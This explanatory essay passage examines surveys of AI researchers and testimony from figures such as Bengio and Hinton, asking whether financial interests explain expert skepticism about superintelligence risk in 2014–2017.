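Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%, according to *Etzioni 2016 survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies predictions about AI. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never".

Etzioni presented these answers as evidence that few experts saw AI as a threat. Russell and his co-author Allan Dafoe objected that he had asked about timing, not danger. Russell had taken part in the poll and answered "more than 25 years", so by Etzioni's reasoning, one of the best-known people warning about AI risk saw no threat. Russell and Dafoe added that the same data could have supported the headline that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable.

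They were right that the poll couldn't measure opinion about danger. Etzioni replied that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data and that his article had offered some, but he didn't explain how an answer about dates could show that an expert wasn't worried.

The poll does make it likely that many researchers sincerely expected a long wait for superintelligence. Skeptics often told reporters that it was very distant, and they could be suspected of exaggerating to calm the public. But 92.5% of the fellows who answered anonymously also chose more than 25 years or never. Their interests might still have influenced what they expected.

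The survey that Etzioni had criticised Bostrom for using did ask about danger. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, including the 100 most-cited AI researchers. According to Russell and Dafoe, more than half of the researchers who replied thought there was at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

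The top researchers gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8%, the figure Luke Muehlhauser cited in 2014. The average across all four groups was 18%. Slate Star Codex compared the figures in 2017 and pointed out that the full sample included people from a conference on the philosophy of AI and another on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across many subjects. People trying to build AGI would have a lot to lose from restrictions on it, so the higher figure doesn't fit the prediction very well. But worried people may also have been more likely to attend such conferences, and the philosophers among them had no AGI projects to protect.

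*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the largest survey from the period. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The invitation didn't reveal the subject, so that people with strong opinions about AI risk wouldn't be more likely than others to take part. The answers were confidential.

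The researchers estimated how humanity would fare in the long run if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 45% chance of a good or extremely good outcome, a 10% chance of a bad one, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

Grace and colleagues also showed respondents Russell's summary of the case for AI risk. Seventy percent thought it pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but only 5% placed the problem among the most important in the field. Sixty-three percent said working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and about 8% said it was more valuable.

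These confidential answers resemble what LeCun and Andrew Ng were saying in public, that the problem could wait. They are harder to reconcile with the most scornful public remarks. Someone who privately saw a 5% chance of an outcome like extinction would mislead people by calling the idea a fantasy. But the median doesn't show what any particular skeptic believed, and the people who spoke to reporters may have been less worried than their colleagues.

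Grace and colleagues came close to testing the prediction directly, but they didn't publish a comparison of university and industry respondents' answers about risk. Of their respondents, 82% worked at universities and 21% worked in industry, with a few apparently doing both.

"When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? Evidence from AI Experts" found that neither researchers' seniority nor their citations predicted when they expected machines to outperform people at everything. That counts a little against the idea that veterans of the AI winters dismissed superintelligence to protect their careers. It is a weak test because the respondents had spent an average of less than nine years in the field, so few can have remembered the last winter. They were also slightly less experienced and less cited than the researchers who didn't reply.

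The region where researchers took their first degree mattered far more. Those who studied in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, while those who studied in North America expected them in 74 years. Many of the first group had since moved to other continents, so the gap probably isn't just a difference between Asian and North American employers. Nobody knows exactly what caused it, but if forecasts can differ by 44 years between researchers from different backgrounds, a smaller gap between companies and universities wouldn't be strong evidence that financial interests shaped their views.

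### Companies and universities compared

In 2017 Seth Baum compared AGI projects at companies with those at universities. Grace and colleagues, who studied people instead of projects, had not published such a comparison. Baum searched for every active attempt to build AGI and found 45, most at companies or universities. If corporate interests encouraged dismissal of AI risk, the companies should have shown less concern about it than the universities did.

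He found roughly the opposite. A summary of his work, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, describes a cluster of corporate projects that said they wanted to benefit humanity and were active on safety, and a cluster of academic projects that wanted to advance knowledge and were not active on safety. Only two of the 45 projects dismissed concerns about the risk.

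However, a project could be inactive on safety without being skeptical of AI risk. A small university group may have no one free to work on safety, whereas DeepMind could afford a whole team. Baum also relied on published information, and companies have an obvious reason to publish flattering information. Most corporate projects didn't list profit among their goals, although many were presumably seeking it. And the people running a project don't speak for the whole company, as Eric Schmidt's reassurances about DeepMind's parent company show.

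Baum's result shows that companies building AGI didn't generally deny the danger in public, which an industry-wide campaign of doubt would have required. If anything, they thought that expressing concern about safety looked good. The result doesn't show that they were sincerely worried.

More recent surveys have compared researchers in different jobs. Cian O'Donovan and his colleagues at University College London ran the largest in June and July 2024. They wrote to 99,516 people who had posted papers on AI since 2020 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the invitations. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reported that researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

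That fits the prediction, and it is the best support for it in any of these surveys. But the question covered every kind of risk, from biased software to extinction. The company researchers were also slightly more likely to name job losses as their greatest worry (9% against 7%), which is odd if they were defending their employers. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't list extinction among the worries on which company and university researchers differed.

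Only 9% of researchers thought that the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 28% of the public in a British survey the year before. This again fits the prediction, since AI researchers have more to lose than most people. But the gap could just as easily exist because people who expect AI to do more harm than good don't usually become AI researchers.

Even a much larger gap in 2024 couldn't show why people were skeptical in 2015. Many of the respondents were not working in AI then. By 2024 the respondents had seen ChatGPT, and several AI companies were openly discussing the danger of extinction, so a researcher who agreed with his employer might sound more alarmed than a professor. To learn about earlier motives, someone would need to have questioned the same people in both periods and recorded who paid them each time.

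### What researchers said later

Testimony can reveal private opinions that surveys miss. In an early example, which Slate Star Codex quoted in May 2015, Russell said he had found that senior AI researchers who had never shown any concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously".

This is direct evidence from the period of a gap between what some senior people thought and what they said. But Russell named nobody, and the people he described had kept quiet rather than telling the public there was no danger. He also didn't explain their silence. They may have feared for their grants, changed their minds only recently, or not wanted to look foolish.

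The most prominent testimony came in 2023 from Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning who had signed the 2015 letter. In August 2023, Bengio wrote that AI researchers confronting the possibility of catastrophe, himself included, find it difficult to accept that the work they have devoted their careers to might be harmful.

Bengio's account supports the second grade of the charge, biased belief, for at least one eminent researcher. The interest he described is an unusual one, since it was mainly his own sense of having done something worthwhile. It can bias people's beliefs without any company threatening them, and a professor with no outside income could feel it as strongly as an executive.

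Bengio also said he changed his mind because ChatGPT convinced him that human-level AI might be much closer than he had thought. His opinion changed when the technology did, with no known change in who paid him. If he had mostly been protecting his funding, he would have had at least as much to protect in 2023. It is also hard for people to work out, eight years later, why they didn't worry about something, and those who now think the danger is obvious may blame a psychological flaw for an opinion that seemed reasonable at the time.

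Hinton left Google in May 2023. He said that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this would affect Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. This is good evidence that employment can make a researcher guarded about what they say, even when the employer has done nothing wrong.

Hinton's testimony is much weaker evidence that he was guarded in 2015. He didn't say he had concealed a fear then, and he had signed the open letter while working for Google. He said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. An expert who believes that has little to hide, so the testimony only slightly supports the charge of guarded speech in 2014–2017.

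It would be far more damaging if a prominent skeptic admitted that he had privately feared superintelligence while publicly mocking the idea. No such admission is known, although many researchers have become more worried since 2015 and could now make one without much embarrassment.

### The interests of advocates

The same points about skeptics' interests apply to advocates, who gained research grants, jobs, readers and speaking invitations when AI risk became a serious subject. Ten of the 86 prominent signatories of the 2015 letter worked for the two institutes best known for studying AI risk, and their salaries depended on donors who thought it mattered.

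Some of the people who ran the surveys also had a stake in the question. Bostrom, Vincent Müller and Katja Grace all signed the letter, and Grace worked at the time for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the survey by Grace and her colleagues. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander praised Grace's team warmly and then disclosed, as a joke, that the lead author was his girlfriend. None of this makes the figures wrong, and Etzioni also signed the letter.

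O'Donovan and his colleagues wanted policymakers to concentrate on present-day harms, and they presented one result as a corrective to "AI safety" researchers' interest in long-term risks. Only about 3% of researchers had named existential risk when asked for the one thing that worried them most. That figure doesn't show how many think the risk is real, because a person who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening.

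Some critics now make the opposite charge, that talk of extinction helps AI companies because it makes their products sound extraordinarily powerful and draws attention away from the harm those products already do. AlgorithmWatch made this kind of argument in April 2026.

Some companies in the 2020s may have benefited from frightening people about superintelligence, but that doesn't explain much about the earlier dispute. A company that benefits from this fear would be foolish to fund doubt about the danger, so the same company is unlikely to do both at once. In 2014–2017, Facebook's leaders dismissed the danger while DeepMind's took it seriously. Both companies wanted to build and profit from advanced AI, so their commercial interests were too similar to explain why they disagreed.

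Some advocates had also held their opinions long before they could profit from them. Slate Star Codex collected examples from well-known AI researchers. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision at Imperial College London, wrote that he had taken the prospect of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, expected machines to take control at some stage, at a time when there were no grants for AI safety.

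Alexander picked names that supported his argument, with help from people at two of the advocates' institutes. Several of the researchers he listed were also more excited than worried about AI. Still, Musk's $10 million gift in January 2015 can't have caused opinions published years earlier.

Other people on both sides had no obvious financial stake. Stephen Hawking, who warned about the danger, did not depend on AI safety grants for his work in physics, and Steven Pinker, a psychologist who dismissed it, had no AI laboratory to protect. They may have cared about their reputations or about being right, but such common interests can't explain why one became an advocate and the other a skeptic.

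### Other reasons to be skeptical

If money doesn't explain most of the skepticism, the reasons researchers gave might. The most common was that advanced AI was still far away. Grace and Salvatier asked some of the people in their survey what the public most misunderstood about the future risks of AI, and 74 of them wrote an answer. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) sorted the answers into overlapping categories. Thirteen researchers said that people underestimated how far away AGI was at the current rate of progress, nine said that people underestimated the distance to machines that could handle general or open-ended tasks, and ten said that people overestimated what AI could already do.

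The answers only show what researchers said about other people's mistakes, and hardly anyone would volunteer their own funding as a reason to disagree with the public. But O'Donovan and colleagues found a pattern that also suggests researchers worried less because they thought AGI was far off, or at least doubted it would ever arrive. Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who thought it wasn't. Beliefs about the technology made a clearer difference to this worry than working for a company did.

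A skeptic's interests might have influenced how distant AGI seemed to them, and this is hard to rule out. But anyone who claims this would need to explain why interests distorted the forecast of someone like Etzioni but not Russell's, when both expected superintelligence to take more than 25 years.

Dislike of hype is another explanation, but it is harder to separate from financial interests. LeCun had complained about hype since at least 2013, a year before Bostrom's book appeared, when he wrote that it had "killed" AI four times in five decades. He was probably thinking partly of funding, but he would have had the same reason to object to exaggerated claims from someone selling a product.

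If researchers objected to hype mainly to protect university grants, academics should have minded it more than people in industry. In O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey, 7% of company researchers named hype as their greatest worry, and 4% of those in universities and research organisations did. Companies had much more to gain from hype in 2024 than in 2015, so the comparison isn't decisive. But it suggests that people who work closely with a technology may simply get tired of hearing others exaggerate it.

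Many researchers had also heard only poor versions of the argument for AI risk. A newspaper story illustrated with a Terminator robot can leave readers thinking that advocates expect machines to become conscious and turn evil. In Grace and Salvatier's survey, seven of the 74 researchers complained that people were too influenced by fiction, and five blamed poor reporting. In 2016, Etzioni disagreed with Dafoe and Russell about almost everything else, but all three agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

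In an article about AI researchers' views, Alexander noticed an expert rebutting an argument that advocates weren't making. The expert was unconcerned because smart computers wouldn't create their own goals, but advocates were worried about machines that would pursue the goals people had given them.

Grace and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. When researchers read the argument in Russell's own words, which didn't involve evil robots, 70% agreed that it identified at least a moderately important problem. Fewer might have agreed if they had also had to give up some of their funding to solve it.
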